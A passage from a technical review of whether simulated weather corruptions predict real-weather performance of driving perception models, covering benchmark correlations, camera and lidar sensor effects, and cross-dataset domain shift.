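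From these results, Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that "we do not need to go into the wild" to capture images of such conditions. Their figures support this only for snow. Scores in simulated fog account for 12 percent of the variation in scores in real fog, and scores under the brightness corruption account for 7 percent of the variation in scores at night. None of the 15 corruptions simulates rain, so they couldn't test it separately. They acknowledge that the corruptions aren't reliable for every condition, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that recording real conditions is unnecessary.

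The design of the corruptions may explain the weak results. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so there is little reason to expect it to predict performance in the dark. The fog corruption ignores distance, so the fog result applies only to this crude kind of fog. Fog calculated from distance, as in Foggy Cityscapes, might do better, and Agnihotri and colleagues plan to test corruptions that take distance into account.

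Oddly, simulated frost predicts performance in real fog better than simulated fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the overlaid ice may affect a model much as fog does. The difference may also be partly due to chance. With 26 independent models, the 95 percent confidence intervals would overlap, at 0.40 to 0.84 for frost and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. Even if the difference is real, frost and fog may cause different mistakes. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, keeps corruptions that rank models alike as separate tests for this reason.

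Making simulated images look more realistic may not be enough for scores on them to predict scores in real weather. *CrowdCC* sets the strength of its simulated rain and snow so that selected image statistics stay within the range found in most real-weather images, but it notes that this doesn't test whether rankings carry over to real weather. Michaelis and colleagues found that how much a corruption changes an image is a poor guide to how much it affects a detector. Fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave local detail intact, whereas one type of noise alters only a few pixels and harms detection far more.

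### How much evidence 26 models provide

Each of the 26 models combines an architecture with a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Agnihotri and colleagues tested some of them at two image sizes. If the models were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the main correlation would run from 0.53 to 0.89. But they come from only seven architectures. Six are different sizes of SegFormer, and five are different sizes of InternImage. Related models are likely to have similar strengths and weaknesses, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

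When the models tested include related ones, the correlation can also be high even if the simulated test is useless for choosing between models in the same family. Suppose a family of four older models scores 30, 32, 34 and 36 on simulated weather and 40, 44, 44 and 40 on real weather. A family of four newer models scores 50, 52, 54 and 56 on simulated weather and 60, 64, 64 and 60 on real weather. The correlation is zero within each family but 0.96 across all eight models, because the newer models are better on both tests.

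The segmentation models may fall into groups like these. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), from the same research group, found that models with transformer backbones handle corruptions significantly better than models with older convolutional backbones. If the transformer models also do better on ACDC, some of the correlation comes from the difference between the two types.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* repeats the comparison with ACDC and reaches the same conclusion, but it refers to the study by Agnihotri and colleagues for the details, so it isn't independent confirmation. Because it evaluates its 61 object detectors only with simulated corruptions, it can't show whether the correlation holds for detection.

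### Better models tend to be better at everything

A good segmentation model usually does well on clear images, corrupted images and real fog. Scores on corrupted images and real fog can therefore rise together even if the corruption is nothing like fog. To find out whether corruption scores help predict fog scores beyond what clear-image scores already predict, a tester has to control for each model's score on clear images.

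Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure for this called effective robustness. They first fit a trend that gives the accuracy to expect on the harder test from a model's accuracy on the standard one. The model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the harder test minus this expected value:

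ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the harder test, and β is the trend among ordinary models. In their example, one model falls from 80 to 75 percent and another from 90 to 76. The second still scores higher on the harder test, but it dropped 14 points, while the first dropped only 5. If the trend predicts 70 percent for the first model and 77 for the second, their effective robustness is +5 and −1 points.

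A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice if the method that made it robust also lowered its accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also compare each model's accuracy on the harder test with that of the same model without the method. A detector trained only on repainted images fails this second check. In real snow, it keeps 89 percent of its clear-weather AP, compared with 85 percent for the standard detector, but its AP is 4.9 points lower than the standard detector's.

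Taori and colleagues applied their measure to 204 image classifiers. One of the harder tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected using the same procedure as the original ImageNet test. Effective robustness to simulated corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation. Accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

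ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so this result doesn't show that simulated fog fails to predict real fog. Taori and colleagues also point out that an average over many corruptions may predict badly even if one of them predicts well. Still, their result shows that a correlation between raw scores, like the one Agnihotri and colleagues report, can be misleading.

A tester can correct for clear-weather performance with a partial correlation. If r is the correlation between simulated and real scores, and a and b are their correlations with the clear-weather score, the partial correlation is

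(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how strongly scores on clear images correlate with scores on corrupted images or with scores in real weather. If both correlations were 0.60, controlling for clear-image scores would reduce the 0.759 correlation between corruption scores and real-weather scores only to 0.62, and the corruptions would provide a lot of information that clear images don't. If both were 0.85, it would fall to 0.13, and a tester could predict the real-weather ranking almost as well from clear images alone.

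Other results differ on how closely clear and corrupted scores are related. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with four backbones on everyday photographs. AP on clean images ranged from 36.3 to 41.3 percent, but all four versions lost between 17.6 and 18.1 points under corruption, so the corrupted scores added almost nothing to the clean ranking. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for models that plan a car's path, found a much weaker relationship. Simulated snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs among its 11 models, and one model fell from sixth place in clear conditions to last. The snow test clearly measures something that the clean test doesn't, but without recordings of real snow, it is unknown whether its ranking is more accurate than the clean one.

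### When blurred home videos predict driving in fog

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 openly available models that answer questions about videos. The questions on driving include whether the car stopped for a red light and how many vehicles were waiting at a junction. One part of the benchmark has driving videos with simulated rain, snow, darkness or fog. Another has 572 videos recorded in real bad weather or at night. A third has everyday videos with other faults, such as motion blur.

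He and colleagues emphasise that model rankings can reverse between simulated and real conditions. Gemma 4-31B beats Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 percentage points in all four simulated driving conditions, but loses to it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in all four real ones. The simulated and real videos show different scenes and have different questions, so the reversal may not be due to the weather.

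Across all 23 models, however, the published scores agree well. The middle column shows the correlation between accuracy in each real condition and accuracy in the matching simulated one. The last column replaces the simulated weather with everyday videos that have added motion blur:

| Real condition | Matching simulated weather | Blurred everyday videos |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Snow | 0.86 | 0.89 |
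| Night | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Fog | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A model's accuracy on blurred everyday videos predicts its accuracy in real fog at least as well as its accuracy on driving videos with simulated fog does. With 23 models, the differences between the columns are too small to matter, but there is no sign that matching the corruption to the weather improves the prediction. The correlations are probably high because the models range from very small to very large, and the large ones are better at almost everything.

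Developers are more likely to choose between strong models than to need a test showing that a large modern model beats a tiny one. Among the eight models with the highest scores in simulated fog, the correlation with real fog drops from 0.87 to 0.35, though the lower figure is rough because it comes from so few models. The correlation of 0.759 on ACDC could shrink in the same way, since the models in that study range from U-Net, published in 2015, to InternImage, published in 2023.

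### Why a high correlation doesn't give the size of the loss

Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real scores can't show how much worse a model will do in real weather. To predict real scores from simulated ones, a tester has to fit a line to the scores of models tested on both, which requires labelled recordings of real weather.

Even with such a line, the predictions may be too inaccurate for a safety engineer. Suppose the models' scores in real weather have a standard deviation of 10 points. Without a simulated test, an engineer could predict the average score for every model and would typically be wrong by about 10 points. A simulated test whose scores have a correlation of r with the real scores reduces the typical error to 10 × √(1 − r²). The error falls only to 9.4 points at the correlation that Agnihotri and colleagues found for fog. It falls to 5.0 points at their correlation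 for snow, which is still large for a safety estimate.

The line may also mispredict a new model's score in real weather. If a developer trains a model on the same kind of simulated fog later used to test it, the model's score in simulated fog may rise while its score in real fog stays the same. Michaelis and colleagues therefore ask developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and provide four others for use during development.

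### Real and simulated weather from the same car

Comparing absolute scores requires real and simulated data from the same sensors. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides both, based on recordings made with one car in Beijing in the winter of 2023–24. The car carried a camera, a lidar and two radars and drove about 700 kilometres. The dataset has 10,117 labelled frames in three parts: recordings in normal conditions, recordings with real disturbances such as snow or fog, and copies of some of the normal recordings with simulated disturbances.

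For the simulations, Wang and colleagues used the suite by Dong and colleagues, MultiCorrupt, Robo3D and RoboDepth, which alters only images. They trained one detector for camera images and another for lidar scans, both on normal data, and measured AP for cars (in percent):

| Test | Real | Dong and colleagues | MultiCorrupt | Robo3D | RoboDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 23.1 |
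| Camera, moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 38.8 | 30.6 |
| Lidar, light snow | 54.1 | 25.6 | 33.2 | 15.1 | – |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58.2 | 22.7 | 33.2 | 18.6 | – |
| Lidar, fog | 37.6 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 | – |

Some of the "simulated" data appear to be unaltered, so the scores may be misleading where they suggest that the simulated fog is far too mild for the camera and the simulated snow far too harsh for the lidar. Several values repeat exactly. The camera detector scores 38.78 on every Robo3D test, including those for brightness and blur. Robo3D alters only lidar scans, so the images in these tests were probably the clear originals. The detector gets the same score when the other programs simulate misaligned sensors, which also leaves the images unchanged.

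The lidar detector scores 33.20 on MultiCorrupt's light snow, moderate snow and brightness tests, and on Robo3D's brightness and tunnel tests. Changing the brightness of an image doesn't affect a lidar scan, so 33.20 is probably the detector's score in clear weather. MultiCorrupt can add snow to lidar scans, but the identical scores suggest that these scans didn't contain any. Wang and colleagues don't mention unaltered data, so this is an inference from their tables.

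If the reported scores are right, the lidar detector scores 21 to 25 points higher in real snow than in clear weather. Snow can't have made the cars that much easier to detect, so the snowy recordings must show easier scenes, perhaps with cars that are closer or less hidden. The simulated data come from only a few normal recordings of about 20 seconds each, so one difficult street could lower the score considerably. The lidar comparison therefore can't show whether the simulated snow is too harsh.

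The camera result for fog is more convincing. Measured against a clear-weather score of 38.78, the camera detector keeps 20 percent of its AP in real fog and 59 to 79 percent in the three kinds of simulated fog that altered the images. The foggy scenes don't seem to have been unusually hard, because the lidar detector scored higher on them than in clear weather. There are two reasons for caution. The annotators drew the boxes from lidar data, so cars that the lidar missed may have no label. The lidar score in real fog, 37.63, also appears in the table for a different detector, which combines camera and lidar, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

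Wang and colleagues used Robo3D's method for all three lidar results for simulated fog, so the results are identical and count as one test.

Wang and colleagues call a simulation good if its score is within 30 percent of the real one. RoboDepth's light snow meets this standard for the camera, with a simulated score of 23.1 and a real score of 25.2. But since the two scores come from different scenes, they can agree by accident. For example, if the real scenes were easier and the simulated snow too weak, the two errors could cancel out in some tests and add up in others. Because only one detector was tested on each kind of sensor data, the results also can't show whether simulated snow or fog would rank several lidar detectors correctly.

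### Does training on simulated weather help in real weather?

If simulated weather has the same effects as real weather, models that train on it should improve on real recordings. Wang and colleagues trained their detectors on normal, simulated and real bad-weather data in turn, then tested them on real snow and fog. The table shows AP for cars:

| Detector and real test condition | Trained on normal data | Trained on simulated data | Trained on real bad-weather data |
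|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, light snow | 54.1 | 37.1 | 52.9 |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58.2 | 39.9 | 59.1 |
| Camera and lidar, light snow | 44.2 | 49.7 | 51.9 |
| Camera and lidar, moderate snow | 59.6 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9.1 | 0.2 | 22.0 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 1.8 | 21.5 |

Training on simulated data made the lidar detector much worse in real snow and had mixed effects on the detector that combines lidar and camera. The camera detector almost stopped working, but it also scored no more than about 9 percent on simulated test data, so its training probably failed for reasons unrelated to how realistic the simulation was. Training on real bad-weather data more than doubled the camera detector's score in moderate snow and fog but improved the lidar detector only a little.

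The table leaves out the lidar result for real fog because it is probably wrong. Wang and colleagues report that the detector trained on simulated data scored 24.42 in both real fog and Robo3D's simulated fog, and they take the match as evidence that the simulation is very realistic. But the detector trained on normal data also scored 24.42 in simulated fog, and the scores for both radars repeat in the same way. Most of the other Robo3D results for the detector trained on simulated data also match results listed for Dong and colleagues' suite in the earlier table. The match is therefore more likely to come from a copying error than from a realistic simulation.

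In other studies, training on the simulated fog in Foggy Cityscapes improved segmentation in real fog, and Anand and colleagues report that their simulated bad-weather lidar data improved 3D object detection.

He et al. trained the video model Qwen3.5-9B on 30,924 questions about videos with simulated faults, only some of them weather. Its accuracy on real driving videos rose from 76.7 to 81.1 percent. The gain was 5.5 points in rain, 4.1 in snow, 4.5 at night and 2.8 in fog. Some of the gain may come from practice with this type of question. The main comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include a model trained on clean versions of the same videos.

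The same experiment shows how a simulated score can mislead a developer during training. He and colleagues trained the model for two passes through the data at different learning rates, which control how much each example changes the model. At a high rate, the model scored 87.4 percent on simulated videos but only 75.0 percent on real ones, where it had scored higher before training. At a low rate, it scored 87.3 percent on simulated videos and 81.8 percent on real ones. A developer choosing by the simulated score would have picked the high-rate model, which scored 6.8 points lower on real videos.

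## How differences between sensors distort the comparison

Wang and colleagues used one car for all of S2R-Bench, but most weather comparisons mix sensors. Changing the sensor can lower a model's score by tens of points even in clear air. A tester who trains a model on data from one camera or lidar and tests it in fog on another may therefore wrongly attribute the whole drop to the fog. The loss from changing sensors depends on the sensors, the task and the class of object, so there is no standard correction.

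### From the windscreen to the image file

Six things shape the picture from a camera inside a car:

1. The windscreen absorbs and reflects a little of the light. It also carries drops, dirt and reflections of the dashboard.
2. The lens focuses the light but scatters some of it, so a bright lamp spreads a haze over other parts of the picture.
3. The sensor measures the light at each pixel through a red, green or blue filter, and a converter turns the measurements into a raw digital image.
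4. Exposure control sets how long the sensor collects light and how much the camera amplifies the signal, usually from the brightness of recent frames.
5. The image processor fills in the missing colours, corrects the white balance, reduces noise, sharpens edges and applies a tone curve that brightens dark areas.
6. Compression discards fine, low-contrast detail to save space. A distant car in fog is mostly detail of this kind.

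*FreqAdapt* (2026) notes that errors can accumulate over the processing steps. Manufacturers also tune these steps to make images look good to people, and *Raw or Cooked?* (2023) notes that the processor adds image content based on assumptions, which may trigger false responses in a detector. Skipping the processor doesn't easily solve these problems, because the same paper found that a detector performs poorly on raw data.

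Most simulated corruptions are applied to the finished image, but real fog changes the light before it reaches the windscreen. Real weather therefore affects every step the camera takes to produce an image. Bright fog shortens the exposure, and sharpening can exaggerate the edges of raindrops. *R³* (2025), a paper on removing rain from raw images, notes that the effects of processing often depend on both the scene and the device, so the same rain can look different in images from two cameras.

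The order can matter a lot when adding fog. The fog formula adds the fog's light to the object's light, so it holds for raw values, which rise in proportion to the light, but not after a tone curve has broken that proportion. Suppose the dark car and the road behind it, with brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.4, are 50 metres away in fog with a visibility of 150 metres. If a program applies the formula to the finished image, they still differ by 19 brightness steps. If it first undoes a typical tone curve (a power of 2.2), adds fog with a finished brightness of 0.9 and reapplies the curve, they differ by only about 6, so the first method makes the car much too easy to see. Cityscapes includes 16-bit images with linear values, so a tester can add the fog to those and apply the tone curve afterwards.

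### Noise and glare at night

Noise also starts at the sensor. Suppose a pixel that shows a dark coat collects 10 photons on average, a pixel that shows a lamp-lit wall collects 500, and white corresponds to 1,000. Photon counts vary randomly by about their square root. The table follows this noise through the same tone curve and compares it with the shot noise of Hendrycks and Dietterich, which their code adds to the finished image:

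| | Dark coat | Lamp-lit wall |
|---|---|---|
| Photons collected | 10 ± 3 | 500 ± 22 |
| Brightness in the finished image (0 to 255) | 31 | 186 |
| Noise that starts at the sensor | 4.5 steps | 3.8 steps |
| Shot-noise corruption with c = 25 | 18 steps | 44 steps |

In the real camera, the coat is slightly noisier than the wall because the tone curve stretches dark values and squeezes bright ones, whereas the corruption makes the wall more than twice as noisy as the coat. The amount of noise depends on the light levels assumed here, but the pattern is more general. A real image processor would also smooth the noise, and probably some of the coat's texture with it. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) uses a better order for simulation, generating the noise in raw data before applying white balance, colour correction and the camera's response curve.

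Glare is harder to add afterwards. A headlamp may be a thousand times brighter than the level the camera records as white. If the lens scatters a ten-thousandth of that brightness onto the coat, the coat's pixels receive 0.1 of the white level from the lamp and only 0.01 from the coat. But in the finished image the lamp is the same white as a sunlit van, so a program can't calculate from the image how much light to spread. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) avoids this problem by calculating realistic light levels for night streets and tunnels and passing them through models of the lens and the sensor.

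Most robustness benchmarks still alter finished images. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) introduces a benchmark that adds low light, weather, blur and noise to raw photographs, though neither of its two source datasets comes from an automotive camera. There is some evidence that results depend on whether images are altered before or after the camera's processing. *Rawgment* (2022) trained recognition models on images altered before processing, with the noise adjusted to match the alterations. With the simplest tone curve, these models were twice as accurate as models trained on images altered afterwards.

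### The cameras of Cityscapes and ACDC

HRNet's 45-point drop from Cityscapes to ACDC involves two very different cameras:

| | Cityscapes | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | automotive stereo camera, 2-megapixel sensors | GoPro Hero 5, 1080p |
| Recorded values | 16-bit, linear | 8-bit, already processed |
| Frames per second | 17 | 30 |
| Position on clear days | behind the windscreen | in front of it |
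| Position at night | – | in front of it |
| Position in fog, rain and snow | – | behind it |

The 16-bit sensor can record detail in deep shadow and bright sky at once, while an 8-bit camera often loses one of them. Models usually don't receive this extra detail directly. Cordts and colleagues used a logarithmic curve to make the 8-bit Cityscapes images, and *Deep Learning Tone-Mapping and Demosaicing for Automotive Vision Systems* notes that designers typically build detectors for 8 bits per colour channel. But the designers of a car with a 16-bit camera can choose how to compress the brightness range, whereas in a GoPro recording the range has already been compressed. A test on ACDC may therefore underestimate how well such a car would detect a pedestrian beside a headlamp.

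The change of mounting is a subtler problem. Sakaridis and colleagues moved the GoPro behind the windscreen in bad weather, presumably to keep the lens dry, so a comparison between ACDC's fog and clear images includes the effect of the glass. The mounting was the same for night and clear weather (outside) and for fog and rain (behind the windscreen), so comparisons within those pairs avoid this problem.

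For example, RefineNet trained on Cityscapes scores 52.6 percent mIoU in rain, 46.4 in fog and 29.0 at night. The windscreen can't explain the difference between rain and fog. It could contribute to the 17-point difference between fog and night, though probably not much. Mounting the camera outside may even have raised the night score by avoiding the smears and reflections that headlamps produce on a windscreen. A tester could measure the effect by driving one route with a camera on each side of the windscreen.

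Another experiment suggests how much of the drop on ACDC has little to do with the particular weather. Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ on each of the four conditions separately, then tested every version on all four. The middle row shows the best score from a version that had trained on one of the *other* conditions:

| Training data | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
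| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| Best other ACDC condition | 65.2 | 46.0 | 69.3 | 63.5 |
| Same ACDC condition | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

Training on ACDC's snow images raises the score in rain from 50.0 to 69.3, even though those images contain no rain. For each condition, training on different weather provides between 61 and 85 percent of the gain from training on the matching weather. The ACDC models were trained on GoPro images, and the Cityscapes model was not. Those images also had dull light and poor contrast, so the table can't isolate the camera's effect. Still, most of the drop from 73.5 to 50.0 in rain is due to something other than unfamiliarity with rain.

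### How lidars differ

A typical spinning lidar sends out beams at fixed vertical angles. *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) lists the nuScenes lidar with 32 beams over about 41 degrees, an average spacing of 1.3 degrees. At 50 metres, neighbouring beams are therefore about 1.2 metres apart, so a car 1.5 metres high gets one line of points, sometimes two. With 64 beams over the same angle, it would get two or three. If fog removes one line, the car may vanish from the 32-beam scan but stay detectable in the 64-beam scan. Many lidars also space their beams unevenly, so the effect depends on where in the scan the car is.

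A lidar's wavelength matters more for water on surfaces than for fog. Most automotive lidars use light of about 905 nanometres, and some use about 1550, where eye-safety rules allow much stronger pulses. Fog droplets are usually several times larger than either wavelength, so they scatter both to a similar degree. But liquid water absorbs far more light at 1550 nanometres. A film of water half a millimetre thick absorbs roughly two-thirds of a 1550-nanometre pulse passing through it and back, but only about 1 percent of a 905-nanometre pulse. Snow also reflects much less light at 1550 nanometres. A simulation of wet or snowy ground that is accurate for one wavelength can therefore be badly wrong for the other, although the stronger pulses at 1550 nanometres make up for some of the loss.

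One lidar pulse can also produce several echoes, such as one from a snowflake and one from the car behind it. Some sensors report only the strongest echo or only the last, while others report two or more. The fog simulation of Hahner and colleagues moves a point into the fog whenever the fog's echo is stronger than the object's. This suits sensors that report the strongest echo, but a sensor that reports the last one might still detect the car, so the simulation would remove too many of the car's points.

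Intensity values may also not be comparable between lidars, even when they share the same range. Ma and colleagues give a range of 0 to 255 for the lidars in both nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another large driving dataset. But some lidars report the strength of the echo, while others correct it for distance, so that a white wall has about the same value at 10 metres and at 50, even though the echo from 50 metres is 25 times weaker. A simulation that treats corrected values as echo strengths will leave distant objects detectable in fog that should hide them.

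Even two lidars with the same beams, wavelength and intensity scale can have different detection limits. Suppose the echo from a car at 50 metres in clear air is 50 times the limit of lidar A but only 10 times the limit of lidar B. The echo weakens with the square of the distance and with the fog on both legs of the trip. The car then drops below the limit at these distances:

| | Clear air | Visibility 150 m | Visibility 50 m |
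|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar A | 354 m | 77 m | 37 m |
| Lidar B | 158 m | 54 m | 29 m |

Lidar A reaches more than twice as far as lidar B in clear air but only 1.3 times as far in the denser fog. A simulation fitted to lidar A would overestimate lidar B's range by 23 metres in the thinner fog. Scaling the simulated range down by the ratio of the clear-air ranges would make it too short. Radars also differ, and S2R-Bench gives separate results for the two radars on its car.

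### Changing the lidar without changing the weather

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, measured what happens when a detector moves between three mostly clear-weather datasets. KITTI and Waymo, a large American dataset, use 64-beam lidars, while nuScenes uses a 32-beam one. The table gives the AP of the detector PV-RCNN for cars at moderate difficulty, with a required overlap of 70 percent. The last column ignores height and compares only the outlines on the ground:

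| Trained on | Tested on | 3D boxes | Outlines from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| nuScenes | KITTI | 25.3 | 63.0 |
| Waymo | KITTI | 18.9 | 55.9 |
| Waymo | Waymo | 53.9 | 64.5 |
| nuScenes | nuScenes | 37.3 | 51.7 |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 21.2 | 32.7 |

The largest loss is on KITTI for the detector trained on Waymo, although both datasets use 64 beams. A likely reason is that cars are larger in Waymo, where the average labelled car measures 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 metres, compared with 3.89 by 1.62 by 1.53 metres in KITTI. If a detector placed a Waymo-sized box centred exactly on every KITTI car, each box would overlap the true one by only 53 percent and would count as a miss when AP is calculated. Randomly resizing the cars during training raised the score from 18.9 to 35.6.

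The sparser nuScenes lidar may explain the loss from Waymo to nuScenes, although the cities differ as well. Object size can't explain it, because average boxes from the two datasets overlap by 87 percent. When Zhang and colleagues gave the detector TransFusion both images and lidar data, it did about as well on nuScenes as with lidar alone but much worse on KITTI, where the unfamiliar images seem to have acted as noise. A detector that combines the two sensors can therefore lose accuracy from mismatches in both the camera and the lidar.

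Ma and colleagues got an even lower score when they trained CenterPoint, another 3D detector, on Argoverse 2 and tested it on nuScenes. Its AP, averaged over classes, was 3.6 percent. They attribute this to the lidars, which differ in range, field of view, density and scan rate. But they also had to convert one dataset's classes into the other's, and the test covered 18 classes, including rare ones such as strollers and debris. Class definitions are easy to get wrong. Ma and colleagues say the nuScenes guidelines include the rider in a bicycle's box, while Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UniFlow*, say they exclude the rider.

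CenterPoint does much better with three broad classes. In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform*, a version trained on nuScenes scores 48.4 percent on the bicycle's lidar without adaptation. Further training on automatically labelled data from that lidar raises the score to 71.8 percent, with gains of 13 points for vehicles, 26 for cyclists and 32 for pedestrians. A tester who used the unadapted detector in fog could easily blame the fog for missed pedestrians that the detector would also have missed in clear air. The mismatch also distorts comparisons between models. A second detector, SECOND-MH, leads CenterPoint by 8.2 points before the further training and by 2.4 points afterwards.

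Simulation makes it possible to change the lidar and nothing else. Uecker and Zöllner (2024), in *From One to the Power of Many*, used CARLA to drive through the same traffic with different lidars on the roof. They trained a segmentation model on scans with 64 beams and tested it on others:

| Beams | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 19.7 | 46.6 | 65.2 | 76.1 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 39.7 |

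Halving the number of lidar beams lowers the score by 29.5 points even without bad weather. Doubling the number lowers it by 18.7 points, although the denser scan contains more information, because the scan is unfamiliar to the model. A better lidar can therefore lower a score, just as fog can. Moving a single 64-beam lidar from the centre of the roof to a corner, where it has a narrower view, lowers the score by another 8 points.

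*LiOn-XA* (Kreutz, Lemke and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough comparison, on real recordings, between the effects of changing the lidar and changing the place. A segmentation model trained on American nuScenes scans scores 11.4 points lower in Singapore than one trained on scans from Singapore, although both sets of scans use the same type of lidar. A model trained on SemanticKITTI, which adds labels to KITTI's scans, scores 18.1 points lower on nuScenes than one trained on nuScenes. Both the lidar and the place change in this second test, so a large part of its gap may come from the place. The paper lists the same score (79.6) for the model trained on the target data in both tests, although the tests seem to use different test data, so the difference between the gaps is only approximate.

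### Can training on more data close the gap?

*UniFlow* gives the most encouraging evidence. Its models estimate how each lidar point moves from one scan to the next. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained them on Argoverse 2, Waymo and nuScenes together, randomly shifting the height of the scans and removing every second beam from some to imitate other sensors. On two datasets with unfamiliar lidars, their error was lower than that of earlier models made for a single dataset, by 30.1 percent on TruckScenes and 22.5 percent on AEVAScenes. In one example, the model trained on all three datasets also no longer treated echoes from rain as moving objects.

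Even without combined training, motion estimation transfers well between some lidars. A model trained on Waymo fails to account for 19.9 percent of the motion in Argoverse 2, compared with 19.2 percent for a model trained on Argoverse 2 itself. But on nuScenes, the Waymo model misses 40.8 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for a model trained on nuScenes.

These results may not extend to detection, because a detector has to learn how each dataset defines a bicycle or a truck, while motion means the same in every dataset. *UniFlow* suggests these differing definitions as a reason why earlier detectors trained on several lidar datasets often did worse than those trained on one.

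Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, worked on segmentation, which needs classes. They combined successive scans into a denser model of the street. During training, their network had to label surfaces and predict which places in that model were occupied or empty. This should make it less reliant on the pattern of one lidar. At test time, it receives an ordinary scan.

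| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | With the denser model |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Waymo | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| KITTI | Waymo | 36.3 | 36.0 |
| Waymo | KITTI | 49.2 | 47.5 |

The method's gains of about 7 points between nuScenes and Waymo are useful, but models trained on the dataset they are tested on score higher, at 69.7 and 74.7. In transfers to or from KITTI, the method slightly lowers the score with the classes used for this table. With a slightly different set of classes, it raises the score from 28.3 to 32.5 for KITTI to nuScenes and from 45.2 to 46.2 for nuScenes to KITTI. These scores are still low, and Rist and colleagues suspect that KITTI's quieter roads matter more than its lidar.

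They also conclude that simply pooling datasets does not solve the problem, although their own figures show some benefit. Adding KITTI to Waymo raised the ordinary model's score on nuScenes, which was not in its training data, from 43.4 to 52.7. But when they trained one ordinary model on all three datasets, it scored 4 points lower on nuScenes and 6 points lower on Waymo than models trained on each dataset alone. Broader training can make a model less sensitive to the choice of lidar, but none of these studies shows that testers can safely ignore that choice.

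### Checks before comparing scores

A tester should first run the model on clear-weather data from both sensors. PV-RCNN trained on Waymo scores 53.9 on Waymo and 21.2 on nuScenes. Suppose it scored 15 on foggy scans from the nuScenes lidar. Compared with the Waymo score, fog would seem to lower the result by 39 points, but 33 of those were already lost in clear weather. The remaining 6 may underestimate the fog's effect, because a detector that already misses most cars has few correct detections left for fog to remove. If the clear-weather score is this low, the model needs training on the target sensor before a weather test can be very informative.

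Converting both sets of data to a common format removes some of the mismatch. Camera images can be matched in resolution, field of view, bit depth and tone curve. For lidars, the tester can remove beams from the denser scans, as Kreutz and colleagues do to match their training data to the target lidar, but can't restore beams that a sparse lidar never sent. Conversion also doesn't remove the effects of different hardware. If a tester removes half the beams from a foggy 64-beam scan, the remaining points still depend on that lidar's pulse energy and detection limit, so a real 32-beam unit might have lost more or fewer points to the fog.

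Uecker and Zöllner propose a check that needs no labels. It compares how the model represents the same spot when two lidars scan it. The tester matches each point from the new lidar with the nearest point from the old one, up to a metre away, and takes the numbers that the network computes for each. After adjusting every number for its mean and spread, the tester calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and averages it over all points. In the simulated tests, this similarity accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how much of its original score a model kept:

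share of score kept (%) = 1.04 × similarity (%) + 1.63

A similarity of 60 percent thus predicts that the model keeps 64 percent of its score. The check requires both lidars to scan the same scene at the same time, either on one car or in a simulator. Uecker and Zöllner fitted the line on data without bad weather, and false points from fog could disrupt the matching, so testers should run the check in clear air.

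A small labelled sample from the target sensor is more reliable, and it can also be used for training. On ACDC, DeepLabv2 scores 38.0 percent after training on Cityscapes, 47.1 after training on 100 labelled ACDC images, and 55.3 after training on all 1,600. The first hundred images, which took about 330 hours to label, provide just over half of the gain. Sakaridis and colleagues also tested eight methods that adapt a model with unlabelled images, and the best scored slightly lower, at 45.7. If the training and test images come from the same routes, the model will look better adapted than it is.

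The last step is to refit the weather simulation to the sensor in use. For a lidar, the tester can place boards of known reflectivity at several distances in clear air to find the intensity scale and the detection limit. Repeating the measurement in a fog chamber at a known visibility gives the attenuation and the strength of the fog's own echo. Each lidar model needs its own fit, because the Ibeo and Velodyne units that Bijelic and colleagues tested performed differently in the same fog. For a camera, photographing the same boards in clear air at several light levels gives the tone curve and the noise. The tester should leave one visibility out of the fitting and check the simulation against it, because a simulation with enough adjustable settings can match the fog it was fitted to and still be wrong at other visibilities.

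## How to separate the effect of weather from the effect of the scene

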